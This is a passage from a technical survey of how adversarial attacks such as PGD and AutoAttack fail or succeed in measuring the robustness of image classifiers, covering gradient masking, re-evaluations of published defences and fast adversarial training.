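| MNIST, trained for $\ell_2$ | 2.0 | 69.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| MNIST, trained for $\ell_2$ | 2.5 | 46.8% | 36.6% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 49.6% | 48.8% | 47.8% |
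| CIFAR-10, trained for $\ell_2$ | 1.25 | 33.6% | 30.2% | 12.4% |

The largest failure is at radius 2.0 on the first MNIST network. PGD with 10,000 starts finds no adversarial example for more than half the images, although the network is robust on at most 3.2% of them. On the leaderboard for this same network, restarted PGD came within 1.6 points of the best attack in the $\ell_\infty$ box. PGD can evidently be reliable for one perturbation ball and badly misleading for another on the same network.

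The network's weights may explain why. Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer and found that only three of the 32 filters were active, and that each of these output zero until a pixel's value passed a threshold. Below the threshold, the gradient is also zero. A random point in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 2 changes each pixel by at most about 0.07 on average, which is probably too little to push many dark pixels over a threshold. The gradient then doesn't show that a large change to a few of those pixels would fool the network. The $\ell_2$ limit allows such a change, but a limit of 0.3 per pixel doesn't.

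PGD doesn't always do badly when a network is trained for one norm and attacked in another. On Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network, also trained for $\ell_\infty$, PGD with 1,000 starts stayed within three points of the region search at every $\ell_2$ radius up to 1.25, although this test used only 100 images. On MNIST, when the training and attack norms matched, PGD with 10,000 starts beat the region search at both radii in the table.

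Restarts helped little on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, which was trained at a radius of about 0.31. The three searches gave roughly the same accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At 1.25, accuracy under single-start PGD was 21 points higher than under the region search, and 10,000 starts reduced that gap by only 3.4 points. Between radii of 1.0 and 1.25, accuracy fell from 21.6% to 12.4% under the region search, but only from 35.8% to 33.6% under single-start PGD. Such a small drop is a warning sign, visible in the PGD results alone, that the search may be failing to use the extra room in the larger ball.

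The restarts also take a long time. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD with 10,000 starts took about 18 hours for 500 images at a single radius. The region search took 150 hours, but one run covers every radius.

### Cycles under a fixed step size

More steps can't help a search that has begun to cycle through the same points. For example, the search might take place in a square box that extends 0.10 from its centre in each direction. The loss rises towards the right everywhere, and along the right-hand edge it is greatest at the point with height 0.01. The model misclassifies only the points on that edge between heights 0 and 0.02.

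Suppose PGD takes steps of 0.04 and reaches the edge at a height of 0.03. The peak is now below it, so the next sign step goes right and down. Clipping cancels the movement to the right, and PGD lands on the edge at −0.01. The peak is now above it, so the next step returns it to 0.03. PGD alternates between these two points forever, jumping over the adversarial examples each time. With a step size of 0.02, the first move down would have landed on the peak.

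In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) save compute by stopping PGD when it starts to cycle. With a fixed step size and no momentum, PGD's next point depends only on its current point, so once it returns to a point, it will repeat the same sequence and find nothing new. Their program computes a hash of each perturbation and stops when a hash recurs. It also stops at the first misclassification, a check that three popular attack libraries leave out.

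In a test on 12 robust models from RobustBench, with at most 1,000 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ per image, cycle detection left every measured robust accuracy unchanged. It cut the number of steps by 42% to 96% on ten of the models, compared with PGD that already stopped at the first misclassification. On the other two it cut them by less than 2%, because most searches used all 1,000 steps without repeating a point.

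Successful PGD searches took a median of two or three steps on every model. On eight of the models, the median failed search had entered a cycle within 90 steps. Raising the limit from 100 steps to 1,000 on such models will hardly change the measured accuracy, even if adversarial examples remain. A result that has stopped changing with more steps is therefore weak evidence that PGD has reached the maximum.

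Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary of the box, not the jumping back and forth across an interior maximum that is possible in theory. They also tried restarting from a random point after each cycle, with a limit of 500 steps per image. Across seven CIFAR models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

Another remedy is to change the step size during the search. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, halves them when progress stalls and then resumes from the best point so far. Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the same seven models with cross-entropy and 500 steps per image. Fixed-step PGD was stronger on five of them, and Auto-PGD was stronger on the other two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

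On four models, however, fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD by 7 to 11 points, a surprisingly large gap for two methods that follow the same gradients. Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD's existing code without tuning, so the setup may explain the gap. These results are weak evidence that fixed steps are generally better.

Doldo and colleagues also compared fixed-step PGD with RobustBench's listed accuracies, which come from the AutoAttack ensemble. The results were within one point on four of the five ImageNet models, three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. They suggest that fixed-step PGD may give tighter estimates on higher-dimensional images. But the ImageNet attacks used a radius of 4/255 instead of 8/255, and the ensemble changes the loss as well as the step size, so this comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

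### What the path of a search predicts

Long attacks take a lot of computation, so it would be useful to tell from a short attack whether a longer one is needed. Durgule recorded the whole path of PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, using a two-layer convolutional network trained in three ways. The accuracies below come from 20-step attacks with three restarts.

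| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For each model, Durgule then followed one 20-step run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images, and mainly reported results at a radius of 0.1. At every step, the program recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular), and whether the model still classified the image correctly.

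The loss curves of the two adversarially trained models were similar, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. This is about what one would expect, because the curves come from attacks at radius 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably measure robustness, but does so by comparing these curves with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy at radius 0.2.

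The gradient measurements are more informative. At the first step, the average gradient similarity was 0.76 for the model trained at radius 0.1 and only 0.20 for the model trained at radius 0.2. The second model was still slightly more robust, even at radius 0.1, so robustness does not require steady gradients. The step at which each image first failed separated the three models best. This is partly by construction, since an image that survives all 20 steps also counts towards robust accuracy.

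Durgule didn't repeat the attacks with many more steps, so the experiment can't show whether any of these measurements predicts what PGD misses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison on 42 pretrained image networks in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026). They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on top for 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked it at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, first with 10 steps and then with 200. Both attacks used five starts for each of two step sizes.

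On ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps, but only 8.4% survived 200. The share fell by at least 20 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps for 17 of the 42 networks. The share at 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with the size of this drop (rank correlation −0.006).

A measure of the search's path did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. It is the extra margin PGD removes compared with a single full-size gradient step, divided by the drop in margin that a linear estimate predicts. If the network is nearly linear across the ball, the single step removes almost as much margin as PGD, and the measure is close to zero. A large value means that the gradient changes direction inside the ball, so PGD may still be increasing the loss when it runs out of steps.

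Huang and colleagues also looked at images on which 200 steps had failed to fool five of the networks. In one group of 478 images, the single step had removed nearly as much margin as the linear estimate predicted, and later steps had removed little more. Extending the attack to 500 steps fooled the network on none of these images. In another group of 283, the single step had fallen far short of the estimate, and later steps had made up much of the difference. Extending the attack to 500 steps fooled the network on 79 of these (28%).

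Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 200 did not reduce the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks. But their margins were much larger than the amount an attack of this radius could remove, so this was an easy test and provides little evidence about PGD at the radii for which such networks are usually trained.

### Which failures each change repairs

Restarts help when only some starting points lead to an adversarial example, as in the two-pixel example. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that they help especially on models trained for robustness, because the attack can then explore more of the input space. Restarts don't help when a problem affects practically every start, such as a flat loss or an objective whose maximum is in the wrong place.

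Extra steps help while the search is still making progress. On MNIST they let pixels reach the far edge of the box, and on ViT-B/16 they gave PGD time to follow a gradient that kept changing direction. Once PGD has entered a cycle, extra steps do nothing, and the compute is better used for a restart or a different step size.

Smaller steps help when PGD keeps jumping over a narrow peak, but they also shorten the distance it can cover. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a test of ten-step PGD on cybersecurity classifiers, with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD became stronger as the steps grew. At 0.01 it was weaker than FGSM, and it caught up only at about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can change each input value by at most 0.1, whereas FGSM goes straight to the edge of the allowed perturbation box.

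Halving the step size therefore doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance. Starting with large steps and shrinking them avoids many of these extra steps. Deng and colleagues prove that PGD with shrinking steps converges to a local maximum on their random networks, though a different starting point may lead to a higher one.

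## Re-evaluations of published defences

Researchers have often reported that a new defence keeps a network accurate under PGD, and others have then broken the same network with a better attack. In each case, PGD had missed many adversarial examples. The evidence is observational, since nobody picked the defences at random, but the same few causes of these misses keep recurring.

### How gradients become useless

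A defence causes gradient masking when it makes the input gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of gradient masking and a way to get around each.

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or points the wrong way. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slightly larger value has the same code, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which uses the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

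Random gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random on every evaluation. A step that raises the loss for one random draw may not raise it for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a very long computation, such as a loop that cleans the image before classifying it. If each of 100 iterations shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left. The attacker can often skip the loop when computing the gradient, because the cleaned image closely resembles the original.

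An ordinary classifier's gradients can also vanish if its scores are too large. The cross-entropy gradient weights each rival class's term by that class's probability, and the correct class's term by one minus its own probability. All these weights are close to 0 when the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, saturates and gives the correct class a probability close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's score leads by about 17, which removes the correct class's term. At a lead of about 100, the other probabilities round to 0 as well. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected this rounding problem by changing the loss.

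Suppose the correct class's score leads the next highest by 12. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the lead to 120 without changing any prediction, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. But the gradient is now exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network on which almost every gradient entry was zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

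The overconfidence that made DDi look robust on film reviews has the same effect without any adversarial training. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports that rescaling an ordinary classifier's scores, with no retraining, raised its accuracy from 20% to 59% under the word-substitution attack and from 20% to 66% under the misspelling attack. The word-substitution attack uses the model's probabilities rather than its gradients, so overconfidence can also defeat searches that don't follow gradients.

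### Nine defences from one conference

Of the 13 papers on defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no certificate. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these defences completely and one partly, without exceeding the perturbation sizes in the original claims. Four of the seven are in the table.

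| Defence | Gradients | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | shattered and random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Another of the seven defences switches off hidden units at random. Its original evaluation used a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

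Masking can also spoil adversarial training. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reports 80% accuracy for a network trained and tested against a gradient attack adapted to the encoded images. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for PGD training without the encoding. The network does not learn to resist adversarial examples that the search misses during training.

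The two defences without masked gradients were Mądry and colleagues' PGD training and a variant that reuses adversarial examples from an earlier network. Athalye and colleagues couldn't get either defence's accuracy below the claimed figure. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that Tramèr and colleagues later examined thirteen more defences, with the same outcome as for the seven that masked gradients.

### Adversarial logit pairing

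Random or non-differentiable components at least warn an attacker that the gradients may be wrong. Adversarial logit pairing has neither. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, add a penalty to adversarial training that pulls together the class scores (logits) of an image and its perturbed version:

$$\text{adversarial training loss} + \lambda\,\|f(x)-f(x+\delta)\|^2$$

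"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 16/255. Its own PGD training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier method 1.5%. The attacks targeted a wrong label, either a random class or the least likely one, and took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255. A pixel could therefore move at most 20/255 in total, less than the 32/255 width of the allowed box.

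Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised the number of attack steps in the released test code from 20 to 100, and the released model's accuracy fell significantly. With up to 1,000 steps of their own PGD attack, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen label on 98.6% of images. Their plots show that the loss surface near some images was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's, so PGD needed more steps to climb it. The ordinary network also had roughly zero accuracy at this radius, so logit pairing had slowed the attack without adding robustness. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they hadn't released.

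Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method more widely, along with two related methods from Kannan and colleagues that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Neither uses adversarial examples in training. The table gives accuracy under three PGD attacks.

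| Network | Default attack | Longer attack, one run | Longer attack with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of size 0.01. The longer attack took 200 steps of about 0.2, and the last column adds 10,000 restarts. On Tiny ImageNet, the attacks increased from 10 steps to 400, then added 100 restarts. For some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a high loss, so an evaluation with one or even twenty runs would have missed them.

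The default attack also ranked the two Tiny ImageNet networks in the wrong order. The network with logit pairing looked six points better than the PGD-trained one and turned out to be much worse. (It was also the only one of the two that had started from a model trained on the full ImageNet, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Adversarial logit pairing may still help a little. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on half clean and half PGD images kept 10.5% accuracy with pairing and 7.3% without it under the strongest attack. On MNIST, pairing raised accuracy by about two points for one training mixture and lowered it by about two points for another. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so differences that small could be noise.

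### AutoAttack

Mosbach and colleagues had to search over step sizes and step counts to find these failures. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune an attack for each new defence. It contains four attacks with fixed settings, two of which are versions of Auto-PGD.

Auto-PGD decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve its step size, which starts at $2\epsilon$. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if

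- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- it didn't halve the step size last time, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

The search first explores the ball with long steps, then takes shorter steps from the best point found so far to look for a nearby maximum. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.

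The other change is to the loss. Let $z_i$ be the score of class $i$, with $y$ the correct class, and let $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ be the three highest scores. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the margin, so the loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the scores. Scores of 12, 4 and 2, with the first class correct, give a DLR of −0.8, and so do scores of 120, 40 and 20. The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the loss would be −1 at every correctly classified point and its gradient would be zero. The formula therefore needs at least three classes.

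Croce and Hein compared these changes on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most successful fixed-step PGD setting and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with the plain margin lowered robust accuracy under Auto-PGD to 49.5%, and replacing it with DLR lowered it to 48.5%. The choice of loss mattered far more than the step-size rule. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks, so the gaps of 7 to 11 points that Doldo and colleagues recorded in favour of fixed steps probably reflect their set-up.

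The full ensemble runs

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy;
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, once for each of nine wrong classes;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

### How far reported accuracies fell

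Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the accuracy was within 0.03 points of that given by a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. They also tested nine settings of randomised defences, and the accuracy fell in all nine.

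Networks from ordinary PGD training did much better than the rest. The main results include nine of them, some trained with early stopping to avoid overfitting. Their accuracies fell by 0.9 to 9.2 points, with a median of 4.0, and all the falls of more than 10 points in the main results were for other methods. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, so the original attack had found about 93% of the images that AutoAttack could exploit.

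The separate attacks help to diagnose what went wrong on the other CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training method | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Level-set control | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Bilateral training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
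| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Level-set control, which adjusts the distance between images and the decision boundary, produced the network with the saturated softmax. Its masked gradients make cross-entropy useless as an attack loss, but the network also has real robustness. The reported accuracy was only three points too high, presumably because the original evaluation used a more suitable attack.

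Bilateral training perturbs labels as well as images. On a network trained this way, the cross-entropy attack reproduced the published figure, and only attacks aimed at particular classes showed that the network was less robust than reported. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the image changes. The gradient-free attack was the most effective against it.

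### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network it lists. It excludes networks with random components, optimisation loops or mostly zero gradients, since AutoAttack is least reliable on those. In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 network at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, after training with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' network was still listed, at 44.04%. The best CIFAR-100 network had 42.66%. On ImageNet, a Swin-L transformer ranked first, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 list, all published between 2018 and 2024, so the list provides little evidence about newer defences.

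AutoAttack's figure seems stable for most of these networks. Eleven of the CIFAR-10 entries had also been tested by their developers with MultiTargeted, the class-by-class attack by Gowal and colleagues, which gave accuracies 0.01 to 0.13 points lower than AutoAttack's.

The largest correction was to the k-winners-take-all network, where more restarts of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Other large corrections involved components added to adversarially trained networks. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of a network's activations from their means. With MeanSparse, the leading CIFAR-10 network had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the same network without MeanSparse. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with MeanSparse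 fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the unmodified network's 42.66%. A differential-equation block appeared to raise a network's accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, but adversarial examples made on the original network cut it to 64.20%.

Masked gradients have also made some privacy defences look stronger than they are. Model inversion attacks reconstruct training images from a trained model, and several defences against them alter the gradients that the attacks follow. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that, with simple changes, the attacks recover much more information against most of these defences.

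### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* reported that a six-layer network trained with rewards on CIFAR-10 kept 55.8% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD, compared with 5.0% for the same network after ordinary training. In the reward-based training, the network chooses a class, half the time by sampling from its own probabilities and half the time at random, and receives a reward if the class is correct.

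The network's 56% accuracy under attack is almost entirely due to gradient masking. The attack used an $\ell_2$ radius of 7, which is 14 times the usual one and allows every pixel value to change by 0.126 at once. Croce and colleagues had reduced a network trained specifically for $\ell_2$ robustness to 12.4% accuracy at a radius of 1.25, so it would be extraordinary if a network with no adversarial training kept 56% at radius 7.

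Zou and colleagues made adversarial examples on the ordinary network and tested the reward-trained network on them. Its accuracy dropped to 8.3%, so PGD run directly on the reward-trained network had found at most about 41% of the images that an attacker could exploit. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the two networks had nearly equal accuracy, at 16.7% and 15.4%.

The gradient measurements explain the failure. Successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the reward-trained network, where each step therefore tended to undo part of the one before. The paper accepts that adversarial regions remain but still describes the unstable gradients as a robustness mechanism, although these gradients only make the regions harder for one kind of search to find.

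Combining reward training with adversarial training gave a less clear result. The combined network had 36.3% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, against 24.9% for adversarial training alone, and 32.4% against 19.6% under Square Attack. Some of that gain may be real, but the combined network's gradients are evidently still misleading. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 7, PGD on the combined network left it with 46.9% accuracy, while examples transferred from the other adversarially trained network left it with 22.6%. I would not treat 32.4% as close to its true robust accuracy until someone also tests transferred examples within the perturbation ball used for AutoAttack.

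### What the usual checks detect

Athalye and colleagues list several results that shouldn't occur if an attack is working. They reason that an adversarial example counts no matter how the attacker finds it.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation must reduce accuracy to zero. In an $\ell_\infty$ box of radius 1, every image can become any other image, so each one has an adversarial example unless the model always gives the same answer. Any accuracy left after the attack is the search's miss rate, which can be measured without a verifier. Even at radius 0.5, every image can become the same grey, so a model with ten equally common classes can keep at most 10% accuracy. This check exposes gradients that are useless nearly everywhere. It is worse at exposing a search that fails only in small balls, where adversarial examples are rarer.

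PGD should also beat FGSM. FGSM's end point lies inside PGD's ball, so PGD has missed an adversarial example whenever FGSM fools the model on an image and PGD doesn't. Comparing the attacks image by image is better than comparing their overall success rates, because PGD can have the higher rate and still miss such examples. These misses suggest that PGD's steps are too short or that it gets stuck at a local maximum close to the image. The check can't detect vanishing gradients, which stop both attacks.

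For the same reason, gradient attacks should beat random sampling, Square Attack and examples transferred from other networks. When they don't, the problem is probably in the gradients. Croce and Hein's main results allow a rough test of this check. Excluding MNIST, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on six of the ten networks whose reported accuracy fell by more than 10 points, and on only one of the other 27, the network with the saturated softmax. On two of the four networks that the check didn't flag, Auto-PGD had already brought accuracy below 10%, so there was no masking to find. The check failed on the other two. On one of these, the bilateral network, accuracy was 59.1% under Auto-PGD and 64.2% under Square Attack, but the true robust accuracy was at most 29.4%.

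On MNIST, Square Attack reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all nine networks. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 88.6% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.6% under PGD. Its first layer ignores pixel values below a threshold, which probably explains the two-point gap. When another attack beats PGD, it therefore shows that PGD missed some adversarial examples, but not that most of the network's measured robustness is false.

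Accuracy should level off as the number of steps grows. Checking for this would have caught the problem with adversarial logit pairing, whose accuracy was still falling after 20 steps. However, accuracy also stays stable when the search can't move or has entered a cycle. *MemLoss* (2025) reports only a nominal drop in accuracy with more steps and restarts and concludes that its network is free of gradient masking. This check alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, though the paper's results under AutoAttack are better evidence.

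Another test for saturation is to divide all the scores by a positive constant. This never changes a prediction, so it shouldn't change the measured robust accuracy either. If it does, the attack depends on the scale of the scores, which has no bearing on robustness.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of this work by testing whether PGD ends close to a stationary point of the loss. The test flagged 11 of 12 configurations with known masking. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

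### Which defences enter the record

Athalye and colleagues examined every paper of a certain type from one conference, so their count of seven in nine is a fair failure rate for those papers. That rate doesn't apply to PGD in general, because researchers select defences for publication partly by how well they do under PGD. Suppose a designer trains 20 variants of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of about 45%, and one of them masks its gradients, so its measured accuracy under PGD is 60%. The designer will publish that one. The failure rate among published variants is then 100%, although PGD was badly wrong for only 5% of the variants trained.

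Croce and Hein could test only defences for which they obtained a model or working code, and several research groups didn't reply or couldn't supply either. The missing defences may well be worse than the ones they tested. On the other hand, someone who tries to break a defence and fails has less to publish, which would make defences look weaker in the published re-evaluations than they are.

A re-evaluation is itself an attack, and a later one can lower the measured robust accuracy further, as happened with the k-winners-take-all network. AutoAttack lowers the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks only slightly, which could mean that PGD finds nearly all the adversarial examples or that AutoAttack misses the same ones. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, as PGD does, and the fourth was about nine points weaker than the others on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

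## Training experiments with weaker and stronger searches

An attack that misses many adversarial examples gives a misleading test of a finished model, but it might still be good enough for training. To find out, researchers train networks against searches of different strengths and then attack all of them with the same strong search. The training search that takes the least compute is a single FGSM step.

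### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet classifiers on adversarial examples and found that the networks could be more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about the label, and a network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of resisting it.

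That can't be the whole explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect when the attack doesn't use the true labels. The paper suggests that, at some small radii, a step along the clean image's gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, identified why a network trained against FGSM can lower its training loss without becoming robust. The training minimises the loss at only one point per image, which is selected using the network's own gradient. The network can therefore bend its loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless point. This gives one-step training a degenerate global minimum, where a linear estimate of the loss is unreliable.

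One pixel is enough to show how this works. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.1 and suppose the loss inside the interval is

$$L = 0.4 + 0.35\,\sin(10\pi\delta)$$

The clean loss is 0.4 and the gradient there is positive, so FGSM moves to $\delta=0.1$, where the loss is 0.4 again. Halfway there, at $\delta=0.05$, the loss peaks at 0.75, above the two-class misclassification threshold of 0.693. Two PGD steps of 0.025 from the clean image reach this adversarial example, but FGSM training would miss it.

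### Fast adversarial training

For several years this looked like a good reason not to train with FGSM. Then Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that one step could work if it started from a random point in the box. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and attacked them with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

| Search used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
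|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

In Wong and colleagues' set-up, one-step training reached 46.1% and PGD training reached 50.7%, so the weaker search lowered the result by 4.6 points. They describe the one-step method as just as effective as PGD training, which is true if its result is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker attack.

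Most of the speed-up also came from changes other than the switch to a single step. The one-step method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while the original PGD training code took 83 hours on the same hardware. PGD training took only 17 minutes once it used the same network as the one-step method, a shorter learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic. Replacing its seven steps with one then sped up training by a factor of less than three.

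Wong and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, one with FGSM and the other with 40-step PGD. To check that the robustness was real, they used the complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. At a radius of 0.1, it proved 96.8% of test images robust for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Verification took too long at 0.3, so they compared the networks under PGD attacks, where the FGSM network classified 88.8% of test images correctly and the PGD network 89.9%.

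In the same test, PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts left the two networks with accuracies of 97.5% and 97.7% at 0.1. If the verifier settled every image, PGD found only about 70% of the attackable images on the FGSM network and 62% on the PGD network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network gains some robustness early in training, then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. They preserved some of the robustness by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping training as soon as it fell. When the step started from the clean image, this kept 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended so early.

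Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Within one epoch, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM's single step had been nearly as good a search as PGD, and the average loss PGD found had never been more than 5% above the loss FGSM found.

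The jump in FGSM accuracy looks a lot like label leaking and is probably the same failure. Testing with FGSM alone gives a suspiciously high accuracy, which collapses when the model is tested with PGD.

Wong and colleagues guessed that a random start helps because training needs perturbations from all over the box, whereas plain FGSM produces only corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners works as long as the search picks good ones.

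Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. After a random start and a clipped step of size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

With the recommended $\alpha=1.25\epsilon$, the formula gives $0.89\epsilon$, or about 7/255 at the usual radius. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the point where FGSM computes the gradient, so the linear estimate is more accurate. At $\alpha=2\epsilon$ the formula gives exactly $\epsilon$, the same as plain FGSM, and training collapsed at this setting in the table above.

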